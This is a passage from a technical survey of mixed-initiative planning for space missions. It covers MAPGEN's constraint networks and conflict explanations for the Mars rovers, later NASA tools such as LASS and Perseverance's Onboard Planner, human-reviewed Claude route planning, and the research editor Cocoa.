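For example, a scientist might ask for the arm work to start no earlier than 12:00. That adds an arrow from a to z with weight −180. The path from z to d to a and back to z now has a weight of 210 − 60 − 180 = −30. Adding up the three constraints on this path cancels all the time points and leaves 0 ≤ −30, which is impossible. The plan is 30 minutes short because the two activities need 150 minutes and only 120 remain between 12:00 and 14:00. The three constraints form a nogood, a set that cannot all hold together, although in real plans a nogood could be far too long for an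 operator to learn much from it.

These networks are useful in a plan editor because a program can check them quickly and because every time within a calculated range belongs to at least one complete schedule. The work of checking grows only as a modest power of the number of time points. If the operator puts A anywhere between 09:00 and 11:30, the program can find a valid time for D without searching. It must still update the ranges after each choice, because some times that are possible separately, such as 11:30 for A and 10:00 for D, are not possible together.

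A simple temporal network cannot express "A before D or D before A". Dechter and colleagues handle such alternatives by splitting the problem into simple networks, one for each combination of choices. With ten pairs of activities that must not overlap, there can be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. MAPGEN kept only one order at a time, which let it respond quickly but created the expedient constraints that later hindered the operator.

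### Dragging an activity

Users usually edited a plan in MAPGEN by dragging an activity to a new time. The developers called this a constrained move, because the program kept the activity within its range during the drag and then adjusted the other activities. A variation, the super-move, could also change the order of activities. The table shows three moves, each starting from the original plan.

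| Move | Arm work (A) | Drive (D) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 09:00–10:00 | 10:00–11:30 |
| Constrained move of A to 11:00 | 11:00–12:00 | 12:00–13:30 |
| Constrained move of A towards 12:00 | Stops at 11:30–12:30 | 12:30–14:00 |
| Super-move of A to 12:00 | 12:00–13:00 | 10:00–11:30 |

In the first constrained move, A pushes D ahead of it. Barrett and Starbird, in *Drudgery Relieving Commands for Mixed Initiative Planning*, show how any plan editor could calculate such a move. Once the program knows the smallest and largest permitted gap between the starts of two activities, it needs only one formula:

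new start of D = max(start of A + smallest gap, min(start of A + largest gap, old start of D))

Here the smallest gap is 60 minutes and the largest is 210, which occurs when A is at 09:00 and D is at 12:30. When A moves to 11:00, the formula gives D a time of max(12:00, min(14:30, 10:00)) = 12:00. In general, the formula leaves D where it is if that time is still allowed and otherwise moves it to the nearest allowed time.

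The second drag fails although no rule forbids arm work at 12:00. The drive could come first, but the program had already put the arm work before it. Operators sometimes wanted to reverse an ordering like this, and the super-move let them. Jónsson lists the super-move among the additions of July 2003, six months before the landings.

Bresina and colleagues describe the super-move as a small replanning operation. MAPGEN first takes A out of the plan, together with its smaller activities and anything that supports it. D stays at 10:00. When the operator drops A, the planner looks for a plan that puts it as close as possible to 12:00. If it finds none, it leaves the old plan unchanged. Here 12:00 is free, so the planner puts A there and reverses the enforced order, so that D must come before A. From then on, A can start between 10:30 and 13:00, and an ordinary drag back to 09:00 would stop at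 10:30.

Even with super-moves, some simple edits took several steps. Barrett and Starbird, who worked at JPL, report that operators often had to swap two activities by deleting one, moving the other and putting the first one back. Communication sessions caused more trouble, because their times were fixed and many activities could not overlap them. An operator who had lined up several activities after a session could not push them past it. Some operators deleted the session, moved the activities and then restored the session, although forgetting to restore it would have been a major mistake.

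MAPGEN blocked these moves because EUROPA could not calculate consequences in a plan that already broke a constraint. Barrett and Starbird proposed an editor that enforces only the constraints that currently hold. The operator could then drag A on top of D, see the conflict and repair it later. This would avoid the detours, but the operator could also take a broken plan to the approval meeting if nobody finished the repair.

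### The schedule that kept changes small

After the first move in the table, the drive could start at any time from 12:00 to 12:30. MAPGEN chose among such times using a reference schedule, which recorded a preferred time for every activity. Since the drive's preferred time was 10:00, MAPGEN would pick 12:00, the closest time still available. This again applies minimal perturbation, here to the times of activities. Bresina, Khatib and McGann report that users disliked drastic changes after small additions, and TRIPS's designers had expected the same.

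The first reference schedule came from the scientists, who gave each activity an initial start time. MAPGEN set aside the flight rules and considered only the scientists' own constraints. It then went through the time points one by one:

1. If the requested time was within the permitted range, MAPGEN kept it.
2. If the requested time was too early or too late, MAPGEN moved it to the nearest end of the range.
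3. MAPGEN then updated the ranges of the remaining time points and went on to the next one.

Because this procedure ignored the flight rules, the reference schedule did not have to be a legal plan. Scientists could, for example, ask for every activity to start when solar power was at its peak. If they wanted both the arm work and the drive to start at 12:00, the two would overlap in the reference schedule. When the planner had to choose an order, it would look for the one that stayed closest to the reference. If it added up the changes in start times, putting the arm work first would mean a total shift of at least 60 minutes, for example by starting it at 11:00. Putting the drive first would mean a shift of at least 90 minutes, so the arm work would go first.

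MAPGEN updated the reference schedule as the plan changed, so each user edit became a preference for later operations. As a result, reversing an edit by hand does not restore the old plan. If the operator drags A to 11:00 and later drags it back to 09:00, the drive stays at 12:00, because that is now its preferred time. A later operation could also move A away from 11:00 if the constraints required it, so an operator who needed the arm work at exactly 11:00 would have to add a constraint to keep it there.

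The reference schedule also let operators sketch a plan. MAPGEN kept requested activities that were not yet in the plan in a "hopper". An operator could arrange activities there at rough times and ask MAPGEN to complete the plan, and it would try to stay close to those times. PASSAT also completed users' sketches, but those mainly outlined what to do rather than when to do it.

To test how well such a method satisfies preferences, Bresina, Khatib and McGann built a simplified version of the planner and ran it on 500 generated problems with 40 activities each. They started from an optimised reference schedule and found that staying close to it improved the results most when activities were short. The benefit shrank as longer activities and more constraints filled the day, as one would expect, because a full schedule leaves few times to choose from. This matters for a mission that deliberately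 requested more activities than would fit. The experiment measured the quality of schedules and did not test whether operators found the small changes less confusing.

### When the planner gave up on an activity

To be certain that a requested activity cannot fit, a planner has to rule out every possible arrangement. MAPGEN's operator was waiting at the screen, so the program tracked the effort it spent on each activity and left the activity out when that effort exceeded a limit based on the activity's priority.

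For example, the allowance might be 1,000 attempts for an important drive and 100 for a minor photograph. If the photograph would fit only in the 150th arrangement to be tried, MAPGEN would reject it even though a valid plan existed. Like TRIPS, MAPGEN relied on its user to make up for such misses. The user could notice the missing photograph, make room for it and try again.

The scientists gave each activity one of five priority levels. MAPGEN planned the most important activities first and could drop less important ones to make room for them. The ranking was strict, so one activity counted for more than any number of activities at lower levels. Applied literally, this rule would let one drive at the top level displace ten photographs at the next. A program can easily apply a strict ranking, but scientists would probably not always agree with it, which is another reason for a person to review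 the result.

In the same experiment, Bresina, Khatib and McGann compared planning by priority with planning in a random order. Planning by priority did better, and its advantage grew as the activities became longer and fewer of them fitted into the day. But random order is a weak baseline, and when all the activities fit, the order hardly matters. The scoring was also less strict than the ranking it was meant to represent. Each level was worth ten times as much as the one below, so eleven activities at the second-highest level outweighed one at the highest. This probably made little difference, because each level had about eight activities on average.

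### Three grades of automation

Operators could choose how much of the planning to leave to the program.

| Command | What the operator chooses | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Plan all | Nothing further | Looks for a plan with as much science as possible |
| Plan selected goals | A set of requests from the hopper | Fits them into the current plan |
| Place selected goals | One activity and an approximate time | Puts the activity as close to that time as it can |

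"Plan all" resembled classical planning, and staff rarely used it. With the other two commands, the operator decided what to add next and the program found a way to add it. Operators could also send activities back to the hopper.

The time the user chose in "place selected goals" guided the search but was not a hard constraint. Trying to meet that time can conflict with keeping changes small. Suppose the rover is to do the arm work at 09:00 and the drive at 10:00, and the operator asks for a 30-minute set of photographs at 11:00, when the rover would still be driving. The program could take the photographs at 11:30 and leave everything else alone, or take them at 11:00 and postpone the drive by 90 minutes. Bresina and colleagues' description of the command suggests that the program would postpone the drive, although an operator might well prefer to wait half an hour for the photographs.

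In all three grades, the operator started the search. MAPGEN enforced constraints continuously in the background, but it did not request the operator's input while it was planning, which Bresina and colleagues note differs from some other forms of mixed-initiative planning. The program never had to infer whether the operator wanted a new plan, the problem Horvitz's decision rule was meant to solve, but the operator had to know what to request.

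Jónsson describes the work as a loop. The operator added some requests, checked the plan's use of resources and anything else the model did not cover, changed what was unsatisfactory and then added more. Operators did this in different ways, and those who added requests in groups had a complete plan at almost any time. They could therefore have presented a plan even if the two hours ran out before they had considered every request.

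## MAPGEN in use: what mission staff accepted and what they lacked

Operators used MAPGEN every day but rarely let it build a whole plan. Bresina and colleagues report that its fully automatic command, "plan all", fitted in nearly as many science observations as possible. But the resulting plans tended to lack an intuitive structure, so operators struggled to explain them at the approval meeting. The plans also often did not fully meet preferences that were missing from both the domain model and the priorities.

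For example, an automatic plan might schedule two photographs of the same rock for 09:30 and 13:00 because this leaves room for an extra observation elsewhere. The plan obeys every constraint, but if a scientist at the meeting asks why the photographs are so far apart, the operator can say only that the program scheduled them that way.

Operators therefore often added requests in small groups. Bresina and colleagues say that repeating this gave a result similar to that of "plan all".

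This account comes from the developers, who do not report how often operators used each command. Bresina and Morris (2007), in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*, add that staff still planned with MAPGEN after more than two years. That shows the program was dependable, but staff may have had little choice about using it, because the mission had made it a critical part of its ground system. They could choose among its commands, so their avoidance of "plan all" is more informative than their continued use of the program.

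### Did MAPGEN produce more science?

In NASA's announcement of the system, carried by SpaceNews, project leader Kanna Rajan and his team said mission personnel estimated that MAPGEN increased science by 20 to 40%. The announcement gives no definition of science and no baseline for the comparison. The baseline was probably plans built by hand in APGEN, the older editor. If so, the personnel had to guess what those plans would have achieved, because nobody had made them.

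Developers of other space planners have published more specific figures. In *A Generalized Timeline Representation, Services, and Interface for Automating Space Mission Operations*, Chien, Johnston and colleagues (2012) list more than a dozen systems. One raised the use of the Hubble Space Telescope's observing time by over 30%, and another halved the work of planning when the Mars Express orbiter would send its data. For MAPGEN, they report only that staff use it to plan for the two rovers. Several of these researchers had built systems on the list, so their figures are not independent. But they reported gains for most of the systems, which suggests that they knew of no measurement for MAPGEN.

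The development team could have compared planning with and without MAPGEN during the tests before the landings. Two groups of operators could have received the same requests, one using MAPGEN and the other APGEN alone, and scientists could have judged the plans without knowing which group made them. MAPGEN cost $3.25 million to develop over three years, so even a gain well below 20% might have justified the expense, but the estimate alone cannot establish that there was a gain.

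### When a change would not fit

Bresina and colleagues say the clearest lesson from operations was that the planner needed to provide better explanations, especially when it could not do something. An operator might want to know why an activity would not fit at a certain time or move any further.

The small plan from the previous section shows the difficulty. It has 60 minutes of arm work, A, at 09:00 and a 90-minute drive, D, at 10:00. Suppose the drive must now end by 11:00, so it must start by 09:30. As before, z is 09:00, and a and d are the start times of A and D.

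| Constraint | In symbols | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| A starts no earlier than 09:00 | z − a ≤ 0 | Mission staff |
| D starts after A has ended | a − d ≤ −60 | The program |
| D ends by 11:00 | d − z ≤ 30 | Mission staff |

Adding the three constraints gives 0 ≤ −30, so the plan is 30 minutes short. The activities need 150 minutes, but there are only 120 between 09:00 and 11:00. An operator who learns only that the change is impossible might shorten the arm work or drop it. But both activities fit if the drive goes first, from 09:00 to 10:30, and the arm work follows from 10:30 to 11:30. The conflict depends on an ordering that the operator never chose, and MAPGEN's screen did not display such orderings.

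MAPGEN could show the operator a minimal nogood, which is a set of conflicting constraints where removing any one resolves that conflict. Operators found these sets useful in the Constraint Editor, where they contained only the scientists' own constraints. During planning, only the developers looked at them, to debug the program. Even minimal nogoods could be long, and some on the rover mission contained hundreds of constraints.

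The nogoods grew so long because MAPGEN divided each activity into smaller steps. If the duration of a measurement contributed to a conflict, the nogood included every step that determined it. The rules against overlaps also applied to these steps, so a conflict between two activities could involve a long chain of orderings elsewhere in the plan.

### Seventeen hours of work in a twelve-hour gap

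*Explanations and Recommendations for Temporal Inconsistencies* (Bresina and Morris, 2006) describes a case based on a real rover plan. An operator wanted to add a measurement with the APXS, an X-ray spectrometer on the rover's arm. The scientists required this measurement to come before a second APXS measurement, which had to come before work with the Mössbauer spectrometer, another instrument on the arm. The program had also ordered the plan so that the rover would switch on the Mössbauer spectrometer before a radio session with an orbiter, because the two could not overlap.

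The original nogood had 49 constraints. Bresina and Morris reduced it to 30 by simplifying the model, and then to nine by combining constraints from the same source. For example, the first APXS measurement consisted of moving the arm, switching on the instrument, collecting data for eight hours, switching it off, and a final interval of almost half an hour. Nine constraints described these steps, and they replaced them with a single constraint that the measurement take at least 8 hours and 39 minutes.

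| Compressed constraint | Source |
|---|---|
| The plan starts at a fixed time | Fixed in the plan |
| The first APXS measurement starts no earlier than the plan | Scientists |
| It takes at least 8 h 39 min | Model |
| The second APXS measurement comes after it | Scientists |
| The second takes at least 8 h 11 min | Model |
| The Mössbauer work comes after the second | Scientists |
| Getting the Mössbauer spectrometer switched on takes at least 4 min | Model |
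| This ends at least 7 min before the radio session | The program's ordering |
| The radio session starts 12 h 28 min after the plan does | Fixed in the plan |

The work before the radio session needs 17 hours and 1 minute, which is 4 hours and 33 minutes too long. With the table, a person can find the one line that the program might change, which would be much harder in a list of 49 constraints with names such as "End UHF_MUTEX".

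Bresina and colleagues describe compressing the mission's nogoods in two stages. The first replaces the small steps inside an activity with the activity's total length, as in the APXS example. The second combines runs of activity lengths and scientists' constraints into single items, since the operator should already know about those, and leaves the program's orderings visible. Together they typically made a nogood about ten times shorter. A conflict with 300 constraints would still leave about 30, which is a lot to read when the whole plan has to be ready in two hours. The developers also considered summarising each long detour through the plan in one statement that the operator could expand.

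Bresina and Morris then turned the compressed nogood into a short explanation. The first part shows how far the existing activities would have to move to make room for the new one. The second part gives the reasons they can't, with details only of the program's orderings. In the APXS case, the second measurement would have to start at least 8 hours and 39 minutes into the plan, but the ordering before the radio session required it to start within just over four hours.

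The program could also recommend a way out:

1. It lists the pairs of planned activities in the nogood that may not overlap. Here these are the second APXS measurement with the Mössbauer work, and the Mössbauer work with the radio session.
2. It looks for the smallest set of activities that includes one from each pair. The Mössbauer work alone is enough.
3. It advises the operator to take that set out of the plan, add the new activity, and then put the set back.

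The advice worked in this case. The Mössbauer work moved to after the radio session, and the new measurement fitted without displacing anything. The same method would solve the small example if the operator removed the arm work, set the new limit on the drive and put the arm work back.

The program did not test its advice before offering it, so the operator could follow every step and still run into a new conflict. Bresina and Morris defended this partly because they wanted the user to keep the initiative and because people learn about a problem by resolving its conflicts one at a time. Both reasons are sensible for training, but an operator with an approval meeting in half an hour would probably prefer advice the program had already tested.

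The researchers had not tested whether the explanations helped. They wanted to do a user study, but there were very few potential participants, and those people were busy running missions. The explanations covered only conflicts that appeared as soon as MAPGEN began to enforce a new activity's constraints. They did not cover an activity that failed because each available gap was too short for a different reason.

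### Preferences passed on by word of mouth

Scientists could enter hard constraints and priorities in MAPGEN but had almost no way to enter preferences about time. Bresina and colleagues give the example of three images of the atmosphere that must be at least 30 minutes and at most six hours apart. The scientists might want the images as widely spaced as possible, but could not enter that preference. If the images had to start between 10:00 and 15:00, a plan with images at 10:00, 10:30 and 11:00 would meet the constraints as well as one with images at 10:00, 12:30 and 15:00.

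Another example is a spectrometer reading that must be taken between 10:00 and 15:00, preferably near noon. The reference schedule, which recorded a preferred time for each activity, could help a little. Otherwise the operator could restrict the reading to a narrow period around noon, see whether the plan still worked, and widen the period if it did not. Bresina and colleagues considered this too slow and primitive. Narrowing the period also would not help with the images, because their preferred spacing depends on all three times at once.

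In practice, scientists told the operators about some of their preferences. Bresina, Khatib and McGann say that operators then adjusted the plan by hand to satisfy those preferences, if they had time. This relied on the operator remembering what the scientists had said, and a later search could undo the adjustment without warning the operator that it mattered.

The developers extended the Constraint Editor so that users could enter such preferences, but a planner also needs a rule for combining them. Suppose two scientists score possible schedules from 0 to 1, and one schedule gets 0.5 from both while another gets 0.9 and 0.3. The first schedule is better if the rule is to maximize the lowest score, and the second is better if the rule is to maximize the total, which is 1.2 rather than 1.0. The developers had methods for both rules, but someone had to decide which was fairer to the scientists.

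Some preferences concerned the whole plan. For example, the battery had to stay above a minimum level, but staff preferred to finish the day with more charge than that. These preferences were also up to the operator.

### Breaking, freezing and questioning a plan

Operators sometimes wanted to break a constraint for a few minutes while they rearranged a plan, for instance to move activities past a radio session, but MAPGEN did not allow this. Bresina and colleagues had designed a way to switch constraints off and on again, but never had the chance to build it.

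Bresina and Morris later described a "relaxed enforcement mode" that removed the orderings chosen by the program while still enforcing the scientists' constraints. This would let an operator drag the drive past the arm work and then have the program restore any orderings the flight rules required. It would not let the operator temporarily break one of the scientists' constraints.

Operators also wanted to keep the program from changing part of a plan, such as everything before noon or a particular set of activities. Minimal perturbation made large changes less likely but did not rule them out. Operators could "pin" an activity to a fixed time, as they did with radio sessions and some scientific work. But pinning 20 activities is tedious and adds 20 constraints that can cause conflicts later. A participant in the TRAINS-96 study had asked for a similar lock on finished routes.

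More generally, users wanted to advise the planner on how to search. The developers were adapting earlier work by Karen Myers, whose advice methods PASSAT also used.

Finally, MAPGEN could not answer operators' questions about trade-offs, such as what they would have to remove to let the rover drive further, which parts of a panorama would fit if the whole did not, or what they could shorten to make room for another image. To find out, an operator would have to remove something, run the planner and check the result.

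A short nogood is enough to answer some of these questions. In the drive example, the operator could make up the 30-minute shortfall by cutting half an hour from either activity, letting the drive finish at 11:30, or reversing the order. The answer is less obvious when several activities with different priorities compete for energy as well as time. Bresina and colleagues also proposed showing users plans that differed in important ways, to help them understand what was possible. A later doctoral thesis by Rebecca Eifler recommends a similar process for problems such as rover planning, in which users refine their preferences by looking at sample plans and explanations of which goals conflict.

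### Were the operators a crutch?

Kambhampati and Talamadupula remarked that early researchers wanted people partly as a "crutch" for slow planners. MAPGEN is a good test of this remark because its automatic command could already fit a nearly optimal number of observations into a plan without help from users.

Some of the operators' work does fit the description. They could retry an activity the program had abandoned after too many attempts, and they had to work around orderings it had chosen arbitrarily. They also ran the energy checks that were too slow for the search. A faster planner could have taken over much of this. An operator who follows the program's advice to take out the Mössbauer work and put it back is carrying out a step of the program's search by hand.

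But that does not explain why operators avoided "plan all". Kambhampati and Talamadupula themselves give reasons for involving people even when planners are fast, including incomplete preferences, incomplete models and the need to keep revising the plan. Incomplete preferences matter most here. In the small example, a faster planner could immediately put the drive before the arm work. If the arm work was meant for a rock beside the rover, though, driving first would leave the rock behind. Even a fast planner could choose that order unless someone had entered the requirement that the arm work come first.

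This is a strong reply to the "crutch" argument, but it does not show that all of the operators' judgement was irreplaceable. The scientists who wanted a reading near noon told the operator so, and a program that accepted preferences could have used that information directly. Other preferences are harder to state in advance. For example, scientists may not know which observation they would least mind losing until they see what else is in the plan. The developers do not report how many of the missing preferences were of each kind.

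Better explanations might also have made "plan all" more popular, but the developers never had the chance to find out. Operators avoided it partly because they could not defend its plans.

When preferences are only partly known, Kambhampati and Talamadupula suggest using a planner's speed to offer a choice. In their example, the user cares about how long a plan takes and what it costs, but the planner does not know the relative importance of the two. It can score a plan as follows, where lower is better and w is an unknown number between 0 and 1:

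score = w × time + (1 − w) × cost

Suppose one plan has a time of 2 and a cost of 8, a second has 6 and 3, and a third has 7 and 9. The third is worse than the second on both counts, so the planner can discard it. The first is better than the second if w is above 5/9 and worse if w is below that, so the planner should show the user both. Real problems may have far more plans worth considering, and Kambhampati and Talamadupula warn that showing too many can overwhelm people, so they recommend a small representative set. Even a few plans would have been demanding for MAPGEN's operators, who had little time to prepare even one that they could explain.

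## Rover and lunar planning after MAPGEN

MAPGEN blocked any edit that would break a constraint in the plan, and operators sometimes had to work around this. In later tools, NASA kept the timeline that people edit by hand but dropped much of this enforcement. For Perseverance, its newest Mars rover, NASA later moved the choice of exact activity times from the ground to the rover.

### M-SLICE and the missing engine

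Bresina and Morris report that lessons from MAPGEN influenced M-SLICE, the planning system NASA chose for the Curiosity rover, which landed on Mars in 2012. M-SLICE belongs to a family of NASA tools called Ensemble. In *Activity Planning for a Lunar Orbital Mission*, Bresina traces this family to experience with MAPGEN and another planning tool for Spirit and Opportunity. Ensemble's developers build each tool from plug-in components, so two missions can use the same timeline editor with different reasoning software.

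Bresina reports that only one Ensemble tool supported mixed-initiative planning with an engine based on EUROPA, the software that had enforced MAPGEN's constraints. NASA built that tool for a lunar mission, so Curiosity's planners, who used M-SLICE, worked without such an engine. M-SLICE probably left users to repair plans themselves, as APGEN had before MAPGEN, although Bresina does not describe its rule checks.

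If so, Curiosity's staff could briefly break a rule while rearranging a plan, as MAPGEN's operators had wanted to do, but they had to make sure that somebody fixed the violation before the plan went to Mars. Bresina gives no reason for leaving the engine out, so its absence does not show that mission staff had rejected enforcement.

### LADEE: planning around a moving sunrise

The lunar mission was LADEE, which studied the Moon's thin atmosphere and dust from orbit in 2013 and 2014. Its planners used the LADEE Activity Scheduling System, or LASS. Two of the three instruments had to observe at particular points in the orbit, such as where the spacecraft crossed the Moon's line of sunrise.

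LADEE took about 113 minutes to circle the Moon and passed six such points on each orbit. Staff could only predict when it would reach each point, and they revised the predictions as new tracking data came in. They sent new commands every other day, usually from a plan that covered 80 hours. Three of the plans that Bresina describes had between 1,094 and 1,486 activities, with 392 to 551 constraints entered by users.

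The existing software could reason about clock times but not about orbits. LASS's developers therefore put the orbital points on the timeline as if they were activities:

1. LASS reads a file of predicted times and creates an event for each point on each numbered orbit.
2. The user creates a placeholder, such as "sunrise", and ties an observation to it with ordinary time constraints.
3. The user drags the placeholder close to a real sunrise. It snaps to the predicted time, and the observation moves with it.
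4. When a new file arrives, LASS matches the events by orbit number and moves each one, together with everything tied to it.

In Bresina's example, an instrument must power on 15 minutes before sunrise, and its heating must start 20 minutes before that. It collects data as soon as it has powered on and then switches off. The times below are invented, with five minutes for powering on and 20 for collecting data.

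| Step | Sunrise predicted for 10:00 | Sunrise now predicted for 10:04 |
|---|---|---|
| Start heating | 09:25 | 09:29 |
| Power on | 09:45 | 09:49 |
| Collect data | 09:50 | 09:54 |
| Power off | 10:10 | 10:14 |

When the orbit estimate changes, LASS moves activities without asking the user, who is unlikely to object because the move preserves what they wanted. MAPGEN recorded a dragged activity's new time only as a preference, without the reason for it. LASS records the reason as a constraint tying the activity to sunrise, so the user's edit still holds after each new estimate.

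A four-minute shift can still break a rule. Suppose a radio session with Earth starts at 10:12 and the observation now runs two minutes into it. The rules forbid science during these sessions. LASS reports the violation but leaves it in the plan. The user can then ask the engine, called Dynamic Europa, to repair the whole plan or a selected part. The engine displays its recommended moves, and LASS carries out those the user accepts. The user can also drag the sunrise placeholder to the next orbit, and all four steps move with it.

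The person edits the plan, and the engine proposes repairs when asked. This seems better suited to expert users than MAPGEN's constant enforcement, since they can see a conflict before deciding how to resolve it. But the engine could not make every repair. If a new estimate changed when the spacecraft would be in view of a ground station, staff had to move or shorten the radio session by hand. They did this often enough that Bresina thought it would have been worth automating.

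People also set limits for one another. Before the instrument teams planned their observations, the mission assigned each team certain orbits or parts of orbits. A team could then plan without knowing what the others wanted, and could even change the type of observation if it stayed within its allotted time. If the planners had to drop an observation from the final plan, they asked the project scientists for approval instead of reopening negotiation between the teams.

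The lead project scientist estimated that planning meetings would have lasted at least three times as long without these allocations. Bresina, who led the final planning, estimated that it would have taken at least twice as long without the automatic updates. Both had helped run the process they were judging, and neither estimate was based on a timed comparison. Bresina's is easy to believe, though, because the planners would otherwise have had to shift hundreds of linked activities by hand every other day.

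Mixed initiative played only a small part in the choice of system. When the mission scored four candidates, the ability to build conflict-free plans step by step with a user counted for 8% of the total. The supplier's ability to support the mission, including cost, counted for 15%.

### What Perseverance decides for itself

For more than two years after landing on Mars in February 2021, Perseverance carried out its activities at times that staff on Earth had fixed in advance (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). Since 5 October 2023, the rover has adjusted those times itself, using a program called Onboard Planner.

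The forecasts behind a fixed timetable are often wrong. In *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover*, Gaines, Chien and colleagues (2022) write that the planner has to handle having more or less energy than expected, and activities that fail or take longer or shorter than planned. JPL's slides on the flight software show how the work is divided.

| Staff on Earth | Onboard Planner |
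|---|---|
| Write the plan file, with mandatory and optional activities | Chooses when the activities run |
| State how one activity depends on the outcome of another | Starts activities and aborts them if necessary |
| Send the file to the rover | Schedules heating, waking and sleep |

Suppose the plan file contains a 90-minute drive that must take place between 12:00 and 15:00, and an optional, lower-priority 60-minute measurement that must end by 14:00. The planner schedules the drive as early as permitted, from 12:00 to 13:30. The measurement could then end no earlier than 14:30, so the planner leaves it out.

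The ground on Mars turns out to be easy to cross, and the rover arrives at 13:00. According to slides by JPL (2025), the planner runs again whenever the rover wakes up, an activity fails, or an activity ends early or late by more than a set amount. The measurement now fits between 13:00 and 14:00, so the rover takes it. Under a fixed timetable, the rover would have spent that hour waiting or doing the next activity on the list.

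Perseverance's plan stays flexible until the rover carries it out, so staff on Earth set limits and no longer decide the exact schedule. MAPGEN also stored a flexible plan, but the operator took one schedule with exact times to the approval meeting. Approval is harder for Perseverance because staff must accept any schedule the rover might choose within their limits. They cannot object during the day, because a signal takes about 20 minutes to reach Mars. *Simple Planner* (Hazelrig, 2025) therefore treats the software on the rover and the system on the ground as a single system.

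Chien and colleagues, who developed the planner, say that it has significantly reduced the rover's idle time. The Aerospace America article *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a gain in science productivity of more than 10%. Mission personnel once estimated a gain of 20 to 40% for MAPGEN, but the two figures measure different things. MAPGEN helped people build a plan on Earth, while most of this planner's benefit should come from reacting on Mars when no person can.

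### Why was this activity left out?

In the example, the planner left out the measurement, although the rover could have made it from 12:00 to 13:00 and then driven until 14:30. This happened because the planner places activities in order of priority and does not backtrack, so it never moves an activity it has already placed to make room for another. JPL says the planner works this way to save computing time. MAPGEN could try other arrangements, but it ran on computers on Earth.

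The mission's scheduling software on the ground works the same way, and staff were using it daily by 2021. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) argues that people will not trust such software or use it fully unless they understand its behaviour. The paper points out that some mistakes are easy to diagnose. If the scheduler puts a photograph at midnight, the user can see that somebody forgot to require daylight. It is much harder to work out why an activity is missing from the schedule.

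A tool called Crosscheck deals with this second case. It shows how the scheduler built the schedule and explains why an activity failed, given its constraints. Science planners can then change the constraints and run the scheduler again. In the example, a useful explanation would be that the drive already occupied the time until 13:30 and that the measurement had to end by 14:00. The planners could respond in at least three ways:

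- Let the measurement end at 14:30.
- Forbid the drive to start before 13:00.
- Give the measurement the higher priority.

All three work. In each, a person changes the limits and the scheduler places the measurement on the timeline.

A scheduler that never reconsiders a decision is easier to explain than MAPGEN, because the explanation only has to cover what was already in the schedule when the activity's turn came. A conflict in MAPGEN could involve hundreds of constraints. But explaining what the scheduler did doesn't prove that no other schedule was possible. A planner who reads that the drive left no room might give up the measurement, even though both would fit if they swapped places. Staff therefore need to know the order in which the program considers activities, and JPL's 2025 slides mention this awareness among ground staff as part of working without backtracking.

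### The drives that Claude planned

Onboard Planner decides when the rover drives, but people on Earth choose the route by setting waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. In December 2025, JPL tried giving this job to Claude, a family of language models from Anthropic that can also analyse images. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describe the procedure with slightly different details.

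| Step | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover | Set the terms of the task |
| Images | Claude received high-resolution pictures from orbit and data on the slope of the ground | Chose the evidence |
| Waypoints | Claude identified hazards and proposed a complete route | Left the proposal to the model |
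| Simulation | Engineers ran the commands on a virtual copy of the rover | Checked the plan |
| Review | Drivers compared the route with pictures taken on the ground | Edited the plan |
| Driving | Perseverance covered 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December | Waited for the results |

Claude looked for features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples in the pictures to propose a route. It joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised the result and revised the waypoints. It then wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which JPL's rovers have used since Spirit and Opportunity. The simulation checked more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's position at each stage and the hazards it might meet. An independent check like this matters because a language model can produce a convincing plan that breaks a rule. Some researchers pass a model's plans to a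 formal planner for the same reason.

JPL's announcement says the model created the route "without the input of human route planners". That may be true of the first proposal, but Anthropic reports that the drivers then changed it. Ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor along the route, and the drivers divided that part of the route more precisely. This seems to conflict with JPL's statement that Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners. Neither JPL nor Anthropic says whether the engineers repeated the simulation after the changes.

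Claude's route served as a straw plan, a draft in which the drivers could find the weak spot. It needed only minor changes, which suggests that it was good. But there were only two drives, on chosen days, and nobody published a route that human planners had drawn independently over the same ground. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also reports that the engineers expect the method to halve route-planning time, but it doesn't give the hours that planning takes with or without Claude.

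The rover's navigation system, AutoNav, photographs the ground during a drive and steers around obstacles between the fixed waypoints. NASA published an animation of the second drive, made with a tool called Caspian, that shows the paths AutoNav evaluated. Drivers use it to understand why the rover took one path and not another. JPL and Anthropic describe nothing similar for Claude's choice of waypoints, so the drivers had to judge the route by its result.

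NASA does not seem to have announced another drive planned this way in 2026. In August, *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) reported that the agency was still testing an AI tool for preparing routes. Two months later, Perseverance broke Opportunity's record for distance driven on another world. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) reports that the rover had used AutoNav to evaluate the terrain for more than 90% of its 45 kilometres, steering between waypoints that people on Earth had selected.

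## Cocoa: a research plan that user and agent edit and carry out together

In Cocoa, an experimental document editor for scientists, a person and a language-model agent can keep editing a plan while they carry it out, whereas Perseverance's drivers corrected Claude's route before the rover set off. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) describe the system and two studies of it in *Cocoa*. Their main idea is to interleave co-planning with "co-execution", their term for joint work on the plan's steps, so that results from one step can change the plan for the next.

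Work on Cocoa began with nine PhD students, who each brought a working document from a research project. These documents held meeting notes, open questions and to-do lists, so the students were already planning in them. The students wanted help finding and understanding papers, but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning themselves. One said that ideas came from tinkering with the material. Cocoa therefore puts the plan inside the document and lets the researcher decide who does each step.

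### From a question to a list of steps

The researcher highlights a question in the document and calls the agent, which reads the rest of the document and proposes several plans. The plan she picks becomes a list of steps under the question. She can reword, add or delete steps as in any bulleted list, or ask the agent for alternatives to a step. A switch on each step assigns it to her or to the agent.

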